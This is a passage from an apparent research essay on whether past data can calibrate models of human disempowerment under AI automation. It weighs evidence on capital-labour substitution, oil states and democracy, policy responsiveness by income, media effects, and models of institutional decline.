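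Even a convincing test covers only changes that have already happened. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) repeats an argument by Eric Leeper and Tao Zha that coefficients estimated from past data remain usable when a policy change is so small that the public would take a long time to notice it. The early stages of automation might meet this condition in some areas of life, but full automation would not. The reassuring results from monetary policy therefore give little reason to trust old coefficients under full automation.

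### Taxation and political representation

A relationship can fail because its coefficient changes, because one of its variables stops measuring the same thing, or because a new influence appears. The link from taxation to political representation could fail in all three ways.

A common account is that parliaments grew because rulers needed citizens to work, pay taxes and fight, and had to give them a say in return. *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (2025) argues, much as Kulveit and colleagues do, that the basis of the social contract erodes if AI replaces most human labour.

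A simple model, again with invented numbers, shows how the coefficient could change. Suppose representation equals c × d × tax revenue, where c measures how readily the government makes political concessions in return for cooperation, and d is the share of revenue that citizens could withhold by refusing to work or pay. If c is 0.8 and d is 0.9, a researcher who compares taxes with representation finds a coefficient of 0.72. Now suppose automation reduces d to 0.2, but the government keeps total revenue the same by taxing the owners of machines. The old equation predicts no change in representation, because revenue has not fallen. In the model, however, the coefficient drops to 0.16 and people lose more than three quarters of their representation.

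Wossnig's simulation gives one reason to expect d to fall. The income-tax base disappears along with wages, and much of the lasting surplus goes to the owners of AI as licence fees. Ordinary corporation tax collects almost none of this surplus, because firms deduct the fees as a cost. A levy on AI revenue would work better, but the government would then depend on a few companies, possibly foreign ones, instead of millions of workers. States funded by oil are the nearest existing comparison.

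However, representation might survive the loss of its original cause. The United States ended conscription in 1973 without restricting the right to vote, so military service may help people win rights without being necessary to keep them. But the American government still needed its citizens' taxes and labour. The case shows that representation can survive when a government stops depending on its citizens in one way, but it is weaker evidence that representation would survive the end of every kind of dependence at once.

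The variables could also change their meaning. National accounts would still report tax revenue, but it would no longer measure what citizens contribute to the state. *Post AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* points out that the division between capital and labour may stop making sense, because people can own and copy AI systems as they do capital, yet the systems make decisions and learn as workers do. It adds that if AI systems owned capital and spent money on their own goals, higher consumption would not necessarily mean that people were better off. Such changes are hard to notice. *Technological Transitions and the Limits of Inference in Adaptive Educational Systems* (2026) warns that models of education may still fit the data well even though new technology has changed what their variables stand for. Estimating the coefficient again would not solve this, because the researcher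 would be measuring something else under the same name.

New influences are even harder to estimate, because past data contain little or no trace of them. For example, a country that taxes foreign AI companies may face retaliation from their home government. Wossnig notes that American pressure has already led Canada to repeal its digital services tax and India to repeal its equalisation levy. If AI companies came to supply most of a country's revenue, a foreign government could gain more power over that country's budget than the country's own voters had.

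AI might also speed up its own adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the argument that electricity, which took decades to raise productivity, is a poor guide to systems that can remove obstacles to their own use. It also notes that resistance from the public and workers could slow adoption. In the three-system example, adoption that speeds itself up would make the push from automation, s, grow over time, and no estimate of k could account for that growth.

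### Which couplings might carry over?

A coupling is more likely to survive automation if its mechanism does not depend on anyone needing human labour. Budget constraints, for example, apply whether people or machines do the work. People who lose their wages and receive nothing in their place cannot pay for newspapers or political campaigns. How much influence a donation buys is less certain, because that depends on what politicians need. The coupling from economy to politics therefore has a fairly stable step, from income to donations, and a less stable one, from donations to influence. Researchers could estimate the two separately and put a wider margin of error on the second.

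Researchers can also choose variables that are closer to the mechanism. In the tax example, the coefficient on total revenue collapses, but the coefficient on revenue that citizens could withhold stays at 0.8 as long as c does. Withholdable revenue is harder to measure, and c might change too, but researchers could at least check whether c stayed constant when countries introduced mass conscription or found oil. A coefficient that stayed constant through several such changes would be a better candidate than one observed under a single regime.

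Wossnig similarly trusts the results of his own model that are close to accounting facts, such as the finding that foreign owners who reinvest untaxed AI profits in a country gradually acquire more of its capital, but he does not trust the amounts. The foreign share of capital ranges from zero if owners take all their profits home to about 70% if they reinvest everything. Even the more reliable results depend on which of the agents' responses the model includes. The agents follow fixed rules, and when Wossnig let the foreign owner choose where to record its profits, he had to add measures against tax avoidance to his recommendations.

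For social couplings too, the direction of an effect is more likely than its size to carry over from the past, and the loop gain depends on the size.

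## How easily can AI replace labour, and how well is that known?

Economists have estimated the elasticity of substitution thousands of times. It measures how readily firms replace one input with another, such as labour with AI capital, when relative prices change. It helps to determine the labour share, the fraction of national income paid to workers. In the three-system example, it belongs in the push from automation, s, because it affects how much economic influence people lose before any loss spreads to politics or culture. The existing estimates come from data on older kinds of capital, so it is unclear how far they apply to AI.

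### Why an elasticity of 1 is a dividing line

The elasticity, σ, is the percentage change in capital per worker divided by the percentage change in wages relative to the rental price of capital. If σ is 0.5 and wages rise by 10% relative to the price of capital, firms use about 5% more capital per worker. The constant-elasticity production function keeps σ the same at every level of output:

Y = C·[a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

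Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, C is overall efficiency and a is the weight on capital. If markets are competitive, each input earns what its last unit adds to output, and income divides as follows:

capital income ÷ labour income = a/(1 − a) × (K/L)^ρ

The sign of ρ changes at σ = 1. When σ is below 1, extra capital lowers the rate of return so much that capital's total income shrinks relative to wages. When σ is above 1, the return falls more slowly than the amount of capital grows, so the labour share declines. When σ is exactly 1, as most macroeconomic models assume, extra capital leaves the shares unchanged.

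Suppose workers start with 60% of income and capital per worker rises tenfold. The ratio of capital income to labour income starts at 40/60, or 0.67, and is multiplied by 10^ρ. With σ = 0.5, the ratio falls to 0.067 and workers receive 94% of income. With σ = 1.5, the ratio rises to 1.44 and workers receive 41%.

| Elasticity σ | Labour share | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | 1.6 times the old level | 2.4 times |
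| 1 | 60% | 2.5 times | 2.5 times |
| 1.5 | 41% | 3.1 times | 2.1 times |
| 3 | 24% | 3.9 times | 1.6 times |

Wages rise in every row, even the last, where the labour share falls by more than half. With only these two inputs, more capital never lowers wages.

### The separate threshold for wages

Wages can fall if AI is a third input to production, alongside labour and ordinary capital. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) models AI this way, as a separate kind of capital. AI replaces workers in some tasks, but it also raises output, which increases demand for workers elsewhere. With ordinary capital earning 33% of income, wages in this model fall only if the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI is above about 3.03.

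That threshold is 1/0.33, and it can be derived from a simplified production function. Let Y = K^α·N^(1−α), where K is ordinary capital, α is its share of income, and N combines labour and AI with elasticity σ. If the amount of ordinary capital and the number of workers are fixed, the wage is proportional to N^(1/σ − α). Extra AI raises N, so it lowers the wage only if σ is greater than 1/α. But if investors then build ordinary capital until its return is back at the old level, K grows in step with N. In this simplified model, wages then end up higher than before the extra AI at any finite elasticity, so any fall is temporary.

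If the elasticity is between 1 and about 3, AI raises wages but lowers the labour share. In *Cheaper AI, More Informality?*, Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti (2026) simulate a 1% fall in the price of AI in a typical Latin American economy, where about half of workers have informal jobs outside the tax system. Formal firms hire more people if the elasticity is below 1 and fewer if it is above 1. In the second case, the informal sector absorbs some of the displaced workers, and the average real wage may still rise.

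### Why the labour share matters for politics

The labour share probably matters more than wages for influence over government. Workers compete with owners of capital for politicians' attention, and lose ground if the owners' income grows faster than theirs. In the last row of the table, wages rise by 57% while capital income rises more than sevenfold. A lower labour share also gives workers less to withhold in a strike or tax revolt.

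If people's economic influence were proportional to the labour share, a fall in that share from 60% to 41% would reduce their influence by about a third, and a fall to 24% would reduce it by about 60%. At an elasticity σ of 0.5, they would gain influence instead. An error in σ can therefore reverse the direction of the push on the economy, and no estimate of the coupling k would correct that error.

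The labour share is a rough measure of influence, though, because it leaves out what people earn from pensions and property and counts executives' salaries as labour income. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) warn that a falling labour share could threaten democratic government if workers own little capital. They offer Norway as a counterexample to the usual politics of mineral wealth, because its oil fund plausibly benefits most citizens. The split of income also matters for public budgets. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) include a higher capital share in the scenarios they use to assess US federal debt.

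### What the estimates show

In the largest review of the evidence, *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021) collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour from 121 studies. The average is 0.9 if each study has equal weight, close to the common assumption of 1, but they argue that this average is much too high.

Part of the reason is publication bias. An estimate and its standard error should be statistically independent, so imprecise studies should not report systematically larger elasticities. But if researchers and journals prefer positive, statistically significant results, an imprecise study needs a large estimate to be published. Gechert and colleagues found this pattern, and correcting for it reduced the average elasticity to 0.5.

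The rest of the reduction comes from preferring studies that compare industries over studies that compare countries, and studies that use the relationship between capital and its own price over studies that look only at labour and wages. With both preferences, the average falls to 0.3, with a 95% confidence interval extending up to 0.6. The paper acknowledges that the choice of best practice is subjective. The correction greatly changes the size of the effect. If capital grows tenfold, workers' share rises from 60% to 66% at an elasticity of 0.9, and to over 99% at 0.3.

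Yet the US labour share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, while capital accumulated. If the elasticity is below 1, accumulation alone can't explain that fall. Other explanations include offshoring, the growing dominance of a few large firms, and automation. Automation can lower the labour share at any elasticity because machines take over work that only people could do before, which changes the weight a in the production function. The tenfold example assumes that a stays fixed, so it describes a society that gets more machines without finding new uses for them.

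Autor and Kausik estimate an elasticity (σ) of 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for eleven other rich countries. They conclude that a lower labour share would raise average wages in all twelve, and that the declining share contributed about 16% of US wage growth between 1954 and 2019. These wage findings depend on the unit they use for capital. When σ is 1, their condition for a lower share to raise wages is that the labour share times the natural logarithm of capital per hour of work exceeds 1. With a labour share of 0.6 and $200 of capital per hour, the product is 3.2 if they measure capital in dollars and −1.0 in thousands of dollars. A change of unit should not reverse an economic conclusion, so their findings are weak evidence that automation will raise wages.

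All these estimates measure how easily buildings, vehicles and conventional machines replace labour. Most such capital needs people to operate it, which is a good reason to expect a low elasticity. An AI system that does a whole job would not need an operator. The estimates may also not hold under full automation because the data cover only price changes that firms have already experienced (the Lucas critique).

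The 2026 models of AI do not fill this gap. Yango describes the wage threshold of 3.03 as well above standard estimates, and supports a moderate value with evidence that robot adoption has often coincided with stable or rising demand for labour. Robots are closer to AI than buildings are, but most of them do a narrow set of physical tasks. Montes-Rojas and colleagues simulate one case below 1 and one above. The evidence they review is mainly exposure studies, one of which finds that generative AI could affect 26–38% of Latin American jobs and that 2–5% are at serious risk of automation. Such studies identify the jobs that AI could change, but don't measure how many workers firms replace when AI becomes cheaper by a given amount.

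Estimating directly how easily AI replaces labour would require records of AI prices and staffing across many firms. Prices have changed enough to be informative. Yango cites an estimate that US AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025. But at that speed AI itself changes from year to year, so an elasticity estimated for 2024 systems might not apply to later ones.

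### Tasks as weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model production as requiring a fixed set of tasks, rather than treating capital and labour as two aggregates. Within each task, machines and people are perfect substitutes, so a firm uses whichever is cheaper. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is only 0.3, so a large amount of one task does little to make up for a shortage of another. They call the scarce tasks weak links. Other growth models of AI, such as Epoch AI's GATE, have a similar elasticity parameter.

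The elasticity between tasks is lower than the elasticity between capital and labour. Suppose the elasticity between tasks is 0.3 and wages rise by 1% relative to the price of capital. If firms could not automate any more tasks, they would raise capital per worker by 0.3%. But some tasks that were slightly too expensive to automate are now worth automating, which raises capital per worker further. Estimates that include this response therefore set an upper limit on the elasticity between tasks. The two elasticities can differ greatly. In the baseline version of the model, the elasticity between tasks stays at 0.3, but capital's share of income settles at about 36% once machines do nearly every task. Further changes in relative wages then no longer affect that share, just as in an economy with a capital–labour elasticity of 1.

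Jones and Tonetti cite computers as supporting evidence. Computing power has grown enormously, yet the share of US business income going to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. The price of computing fell faster than its use grew, as one would expect if computing complements other inputs.

Weak links greatly reduce the gains from partial automation. Suppose machines could perform some group of tasks in unlimited amounts, and that those tasks now account for a fraction v of income. Output would rise by a factor of

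(1/(1 − v))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of the US economy, so unlimited software would raise output by just under 1%. Cognitive work accounts for roughly a third, and unlimited cognitive work would raise output by 19%. This second result depends heavily on the elasticity. The gain would be 50% at an elasticity of 0.5, output would more than triple at 0.75, and the gain grows without limit as the elasticity approaches 1. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) is a Conversable Economist blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's summary of this work. It also reports a gain of 19%, but from automating half of all inputs. The formula gives that figure at an elasticity of 0.2.

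### Measuring past automation

To calibrate the model, Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate what fraction of tasks machines had taken over in each decade. For each industry, the tool listed at least 100 essential tasks that already existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do. It then estimated how far each task was automated at roughly ten-year intervals, and Jones and Tonetti averaged the estimates. For US private business, the automated fraction rises from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did, compared with 4.2% in the computer industry.

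They also assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. From this and the automation rates, they infer that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If automation had stopped in 1950, private business would have lost at least 87% of its later growth in total factor productivity, the growth that extra capital and labour do not explain. Machines would have kept getting better at the tasks already automated, but output would have depended more and more on the remaining tasks.

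Jones and Tonetti call this a "heroic measurement". They had not yet repeated the queries enough times to calculate standard errors, and repetition would not reveal a bias present in all of ChatGPT's answers. Their robustness checks show that if the true automation rate were half of ChatGPT's figure, the machines' minimum advantage in private business would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

### Two projections

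The model can also project growth from a feedback loop in which automation speeds up research and research leads to more automation. The strength of this feedback, Φ, works much like the loop gain in the three-system example. If Φ is below 1, growth in income per person settles at n·Φ/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth. If Φ is above 1, growth keeps accelerating until income becomes infinite at a finite date. Infinite income is physically impossible, so something outside the model must intervene by then.

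In the calibration to past patterns in private business, Φ is 0.95. With population growth of 1%, long-run economic growth is 19% a year, but the economy approaches that rate so slowly that growth is only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, incomes are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the other calibration, AI makes machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Φ is 2.06, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

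The slow case is less secure than its link to historical data suggests, because Φ is so close to 1. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate formula for Φ in terms of the automation rate. Halving that rate, with everything else unchanged, reduces Φ from about 1 to 0.57 and long-run growth to 1.3% a year. That is below the current 2%, so growth would no longer accelerate.

The numbers have also changed between drafts. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti put the machines' advantage at five points or more and projected incomes 19% above trend in 2060. The figures above come from the March version. They released another version in May, and Jones's slides from that month, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), show growth reaching 13% in the fast case and changing little in the slow one. A later version uses an elasticity of 0.2, according to a critical blog post, Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and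 limits to economic growth* (2026). The broad conclusion that weak links delay the acceleration has not changed.

For the labour share, the most important assumption is what happens to the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti run each calibration three ways:

| The last tasks | Labour share in the long run | Growth in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| People always do 3% of tasks | approaches 100% | falls to 0.5% a year |
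| The human fraction shrinks towards zero but never reaches it | stays near 63% | depends on Φ |
| Machines eventually do every task | falls to zero | explosive |

All three versions fit the same history, and in the slow calibration their growth paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years. Past data therefore can't show whether workers will end up with nearly all of national income or none of it. In the first row, everyone shares in the high wages for the remaining tasks because the model treats workers as interchangeable. If those tasks needed rare skills, most people might earn little even with a labour share near 100%.

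### Does full automation remove the weak links?

Bayesian Investor argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. The post claims that AI became able to learn general skills about a decade ago, and that data ending between 2017 and 2023 are too old to show the consequences. It predicts that general-purpose robots will match people at most economically important physical work by around 2030, after which the remaining bottlenecks will be inputs such as energy. It also predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. Its main evidence is the rapid increase in the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by the testing organisation METR. Those are largely software tasks, and the extension to physical work is the blogger's conjecture.

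In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) criticises the structure of the model. It assumes that a new idea improves machines across all tasks in fixed proportions, whereas real companies have strong reasons to direct research at whichever task is holding up production. It also doesn't distinguish AI research from other research, so it can't represent AI that improves itself. It has no digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human workforce. Addressing any of these limitations would probably make the acceleration come sooner. Coey has not built a model that does so, and admits that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them.

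Jones replies that growth accelerates only after machines have removed the vast majority of weak links, which takes time. Computers invert matrices almost instantly, for example, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Self-driving cars were still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 race between driverless vehicles. There are more radiologists than in 2016, when the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them, and they are better paid. These examples show that automating part of a job need not reduce demand for the people who do it. They are much weaker evidence about AI that can do every part of a job, and Jones expects wages to fall where that happens, such as in driving for Uber.

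The two sides disagree more about when full automation will arrive than about its effects. Jones and Tonetti's model produces explosive growth and a labour share of zero once machines do every task, whether the elasticity is 0.2 or 0.3. Bayesian Investor's claim is therefore right about the labour share but too strong about growth, because if energy or land became the scarce input, the elasticity would still determine how much that scarcity held back output. The owners of the scarce input would also receive much of the income that once went to workers. Jones notes that a fully automated economy would have an enormous amount to redistribute. Whether governments redistributed it would depend on how much political influence people kept after losing their wages.

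## Can historical analogues supply the numbers?

Historical analogues can supply rough ranges for some couplings between the economy, politics and culture, but these are too wide to show whether a coupling is above or below its critical value. An analogue is a past case in which a similar mechanism operated under different conditions. For example, governments funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens' work and taxes, as governments might if AI did most of the work.

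### Oil revenue and democracy

According to the theory of the oil state, a ruler with oil revenue can keep taxes low and spend heavily on supporters, which weakens the demand for representation. Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI profits to have a similar effect.

Many studies have found that oil-rich countries are less democratic. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that comparisons between countries can confuse the effect of oil with that of other lasting differences. They collected data going back to 1800 and tested whether countries became less democratic as their own income from natural resources rose. They found no such tendency, and in many versions of the test, higher resource income went with more democracy.

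Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the link between oil and democracy depends on the period. Until the late 1960s, a few international companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. In the 1970s, governments nationalised the industry or renegotiated their contracts, and by one estimate the governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at about the same rate. After 1980, the other countries became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers.

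Andersen and Ross also criticise comparing oil states only with their own past. These states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil moved much further towards democracy in the same years. Without that comparison, the oil states' gains look like evidence that oil did no harm.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Andersen and Ross estimate that an increase of one standard deviation in oil income, or $2,618 per person, lowers a country's score on a 100-point democracy scale over five years by 1 point if they date the change to 1980, and by 4.7 points if they date it to 1984. Neither year is an obvious choice, because governments took control of their oil gradually and at different times. Even with the best-fitting date, oil explains only 0.34% of the variation in democracy within countries since 1945, and about 3% among oil producers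 after 1984.

For AI, the change in the 1970s may matter more than either estimate. Oil had no clear effect on democracy while foreign companies kept the profits, but harmed it once governments collected them. If most AI profits go to companies abroad, as they can in Wossnig's simulation, the oil states of the 1950s may be a better guide than those of the 1990s. Governments would then lose the revenue from taxing wages without replacing it, and the theory of the oil state does not cover that case.

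Another mismatch is that oil seems mainly to keep authoritarian governments in power. Andersen and Ross cite studies in which it has no effect, on average, on existing democracies, where people have the most political influence to lose. *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll, 2026) examines Guyana, a fragile and ethnically divided democracy that discovered vast oil deposits in 2015. Oil now provides over 37% of government revenue, so if oil damages democracy anywhere, it should do so there. After losing the 2020 election, the government refused to give up power for five months, which Swenson and Schmoll blame on winner-take-all electoral rules and the parties' weak commitment to democracy, both of which predate the oil. Guyana began commercial production only in 2019, so a slower effect could still appear.

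Effects also differ from place to place. In *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, Ahmadov (2013) combined the results of earlier studies and found that oil was negatively associated with democracy overall, but that the association varied notably between world regions and institutional settings. Masi and Ricciuti also report that the effect differs between countries. A modeller who uses the average effect from this research should therefore include its variation too.

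### Income and influence over policy

In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tested whose preferences American policy follows. They used 1,779 survey questions, asked between 1981 and 2002, about proposed policy changes. For each proposal, they estimated support among people at the 50th (median) and 90th income percentiles, recorded the positions of interest groups, and checked whether the government adopted the change within four years. In their main model, the coefficient on preferences was 0.76 for high-income people and 0.03 for people with median incomes. They concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence.

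Bashir (2015) showed that this method can badly underestimate the influence of average citizens. The two income groups' preferences have a correlation of 0.78 even after correction for survey error, so it is hard to tell from the data which group the government responds to. Bashir simulated data with the same correlations and gave the median group a true coefficient of about 0.4, over half that of the high-income group. The method still estimated the median group's coefficient as practically zero in more than 20% of trials. Bashir estimated that a true value of 0.41 was about 40% as likely as 0.03 to produce the published result. Gilens and Page's data therefore only weakly favour a very small influence.

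Simple counts from the same data show a smaller gap. The government adopted 47% of the changes that at least 80% of median-income people favoured, and 52% of the changes that at least 80% of high-income people favoured. When the two groups disagreed, each got its way about equally often.

In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, Enns (2026) argues that much of this research went wrong by analysing only the policies on which income groups differ. That choice can produce Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in part of the data disappears or reverses in the whole. Enns is criticising the finding that policy ignores people with low and middle incomes, but the criticism seems to apply equally to Bashir's count of disagreements, which selects cases in the same way.

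Each coefficient from this research describes how closely policy followed a group's wishes over two decades. Even if undisputed, it would not be a coupling strength, which also requires knowing how that relationship changes when the group becomes poorer. To estimate this change, researchers would have to repeat the analysis for periods or countries with different income distributions, and each analysis would face the same problem of correlated preferences.

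The studies are more useful for setting a model's starting point. If the coefficients are 0.03 and 0.76, people with median incomes have about 4% of the two groups' combined weight, so most people have almost no direct influence over policy left to lose, whatever the value of k. If the first coefficient is really 0.4, their share is 34%.

### Television and votes

Research on television offers evidence about how culture affects politics. Fox News, a conservative American cable channel, launched in October 1996, and by November 2000 it was available in about 20% of towns. In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared voting in 9,256 towns with and without the channel. Between the presidential elections of 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that had it.

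This design works only if cable companies did not choose towns that were already turning Republican. DellaVigna and Kaplan found that the channel's arrival looked largely haphazard after they controlled for other characteristics of the towns. In *Bias in Cable News* (2017), Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu instead used differences in the channel's number in the local line-up. People watch low-numbered channels more, and the number has little to do with local politics. Where the number led people to watch 2.5 more minutes of Fox News a week, the Republican share was 0.3 points higher.

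Estimating a total effect from these differences is harder. DellaVigna and Kaplan's results imply that Fox News persuaded between 3% and 28% of its viewers to vote Republican, depending on how they measured the audience. Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that without the channel, the Republican share would have been about half a point lower in 2000 and over six points lower in 2008, when the channel had more viewers and a more conservative slant. The 2008 estimate relies on applying a model of how people choose their news and change their minds to changes in viewing much larger than a few extra minutes.

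Another limitation is that these studies measure how far control of the media can shift votes, which is different from the loss of human influence. A voter who switches parties because of a television channel still has a vote that politicians need, and people owned and ran the channel. To use the studies in a model of disempowerment, a researcher would need a separate estimate of how far AI systems, rather than people, decide what the media promote.

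### Converting a study into a coupling strength

Before using an analogue, a researcher should check that its mechanism could still operate under full automation, since a relationship that depended on the need for human labour may no longer hold. The researcher then has to convert the result into the model's units, and the assumptions this requires can matter as much as the study itself.

Andersen and Ross estimate that $2,618 of extra oil income per person lowers the democracy score by 1 to 4.7 points over five years. To convert this into a coupling, we assume that a point on that scale equals a percentage point of political influence, and that the extra oil reduces citizens' economic influence by 20 percentage points because the government needs their taxes less. Both assumptions are invented. Dividing the political loss by five years and by 0.20 gives a coupling between 0.010 and 0.047.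 The top of that range is just below the critical value of 0.05 in the three-system example.

But people in the example also regain a tenth of their lost political influence each year, so the loss that remains after five years is smaller than the total that oil caused. Correcting for this raises the range to between 0.013 and 0.060, so its upper end is now above the critical value. If the extra oil reduced economic influence by only 10 points, both figures would double.

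The pattern over time does not match either. Andersen and Ross's estimates imply that the drop in democracy eventually shrinks, to 0.6 or 2.9 points. In the three-system example, a constant economic loss would make the political loss grow until the political loss levelled off. A researcher can always choose k to match the five-year figure, but the equation would still be wrong about the later years.

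The available analogues also leave most of the links without estimates. The studies of oil and income cover the link from the economy to politics, and the television studies cover the link from culture to politics. If a modeller used only these and set the other four links to zero, the loop gain would be exactly zero, because politics would affect neither the economy nor culture. The model would then rule out runaway losses only because nobody had estimated the return links. The cross-country studies by Spaiser and colleagues and by Ruck and colleagues cover some of those links, but they disagree about which ones matter.

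### Pooling several analogues

Suppose a researcher converts four analogues for the same link into couplings of 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.07. These numbers are invented, and for simplicity each is exact for its own case. Their mean is 0.04 and their standard deviation, s, is about 0.022, so the standard error of the mean is s/√4, or about 0.011.

The standard error describes uncertainty about the average of all such cases. A fully automated society would be one new case, which could differ from the average as much as the four analogues do. The spread for a new case is therefore

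s × √(1 + 1/n) = 0.0216 × √1.25 ≈ 0.024

where n is the number of analogues. Collecting more of them would reduce the standard error but barely change this spread. With a hundred analogues that varied as much as these four, the standard error would be 0.002 and the spread for a new case would still be 0.022.

The table gives the probability that the coupling is above 0.05, using a t-distribution, which allows for the small number of cases.

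| Assumption | Central estimate | Spread | Probability that k is above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation matches the average analogue | 0.04 | 0.011 | 21% |
| It differs from the average as much as the analogues do | 0.04 | 0.024 | 35% |
| It differs twice as much | 0.04 | 0.048 | 42% |
| It differs as much as the analogues do, but the researcher leaves out the 0.07 case | 0.03 | 0.012 | 11% |

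Using only the standard error puts the risk of runaway losses at about a fifth, but the analogues support a figure of roughly a third. Leaving out one case lowers that figure to about a tenth, so what counts as an analogue matters more than the statistical method. Researchers should decide what counts before they see the estimates, and they should be wary of famous cases, which may be famous because their effects were large.

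A fully automated society would probably differ from past societies more than they differ from one another. This is a reason to widen the spread further, though no statistical rule determines by how much. As the spread grows, the probability approaches 50% whatever the central estimate is, so a result close to 50% may only mean that the analogues provided very little information.

The calculation also assumes that the four estimates are independent. If two of them come from the same countries in the same decades, they share many errors, and the researcher has fewer than four separate pieces of evidence.

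### Sahoo's rates of institutional decline

Sahoo's model of institutional decline also takes its numbers from past cases. Its central equation is

Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ × (1 − δDₜ − αuₜ)

Here C is institutions' capacity to contest AI recommendations, D is the share of decisions they delegate to AI, and u is 1 in a year when that capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. The delegation rate, δ, is 8% a year and the disuse rate, α, is 9%.

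Sahoo converts figures to yearly rates inconsistently. To support the delegation rate, Sahoo cites an experiment in which people's ability to correct an AI system's decisions fell by 10–15% a month, but treats this as evidence for a yearly rate of about 10–15%. A loss of 10% a month compounds to 72% a year, and 15% a month to 86%. At 72% a year, capacity would fall below a tenth of its original level within two years. Either the monthly figures don't apply to whole institutions, in which case they can't support the 8%, or capacity falls far too slowly in the model. Sahoo also uses losses per task cycle or per change of personnel, which need converting too before they can be compared with a yearly rate.

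Some of the citations look doubtful too. For the claim that complex skills fade by 10–20% a month without practice, Sahoo cites a 2009 article called *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. For losses when organisations change leaders, Sahoo cites a 2021 paper whose title is about superintelligence and corporate capitalism. Sahoo also credits a 1989 book with tracking the privatisation of British prisons, but Britain's first privately run prison opened in 1992. The rates may still be right, but they have less support than the list of references suggests.

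Sahoo's model reaches the same endpoint in all three settings tested because its equation has no recovery term. Adding one changes that endpoint. Suppose institutions delegate everything and leave their capacity unused, but rebuild 10% of their lost capacity each year. This rate is invented, as it was in the three-system example. Capacity then settles at 0.10/(0.10 + δ + α) of its original level.

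| Setting | Delegation rate δ | Disuse rate α | Sahoo's time to irreversibility | Final capacity with 10% recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3% | 2% | 40–50 years | 67% |
| Baseline | 8% | 9% | 15–20 years | 37% |
| Fast | 15% | 15% | 8–12 years | 25% |

If the point of no return were at 30% of original capacity, only the fast setting would reach it. The endpoint would then depend on the parameters, so the evidence for each rate would matter a lot.

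Sahoo argues that recovery becomes infeasible once capacity is low, because rebuilding human expertise would have to compete for money with better AI systems. That could justify leaving recovery below the threshold out of the equation. But Sahoo also states that institutions above the threshold can still rebuild, and the equation leaves out that recovery too. Sahoo also reports that capacity recovers under a full package of reforms, which the published equation cannot produce.

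Sahoo uses US federal spending on prevention, such as long-term planning and preparedness, as a test against history. This spending fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, after adjusting for inflation. Sahoo describes this as a fall from about 86% to 52% of total federal spending. That cannot be right, because $150 billion is 86% of about $174 billion, and the 2007 federal budget was well over $2 trillion. The percentages make more sense as shares of prevention and crisis spending combined.

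The dollar figures imply an average decline of 2.8% a year. That is much closer to the slow setting, in which capacity falls by up to 5% a year, than to the baseline, in which it falls by up to 17%. Sahoo accepts that the parameters are very uncertain and that a proper test would need more than 30 years of data from many institutions. The data would also have to measure capacity rather than spending, because officials with a smaller planning budget may still be able to reject a bad recommendation.

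## What does climate economics show about calibrating without data?

Climate economists have spent more than thirty years calibrating models for warming of 3, 4 or even 6°C, which no modern economy has experienced. To weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the benefit, they need a damage function, which gives the share of economic output the world loses at each level of warming. Two damage functions can give almost the same losses for the warming so far and still lead to very different policies.

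### How Nordhaus calibrated DICE

The best-known damage function belongs to DICE, which the economist William Nordhaus developed around 1990. DICE is an integrated assessment model, which joins equations for the economy to equations for the climate, a format GATE borrows for AI. In DICE, production causes emissions, emissions raise the temperature, and warming reduces output. The modeller looks for the path of emissions cuts that gives people the greatest welfare over time.

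Nordhaus made his first estimate of climate damage in 1991 by examining the American economy sector by sector. He judged that only about 3% of output, mainly from farming and forestry, was highly exposed to the climate. The losses he could measure from 3°C of warming came to about 0.25% of national income. He raised this to 1% to allow for what he had left out, and wrote that his hunch was that the total would not exceed 2%. Dietz and Stern (2014), in *Endogenous growth, convexity of damages and climate risk*, recount that the optimal emissions cut in his model was 11% with medium damages.

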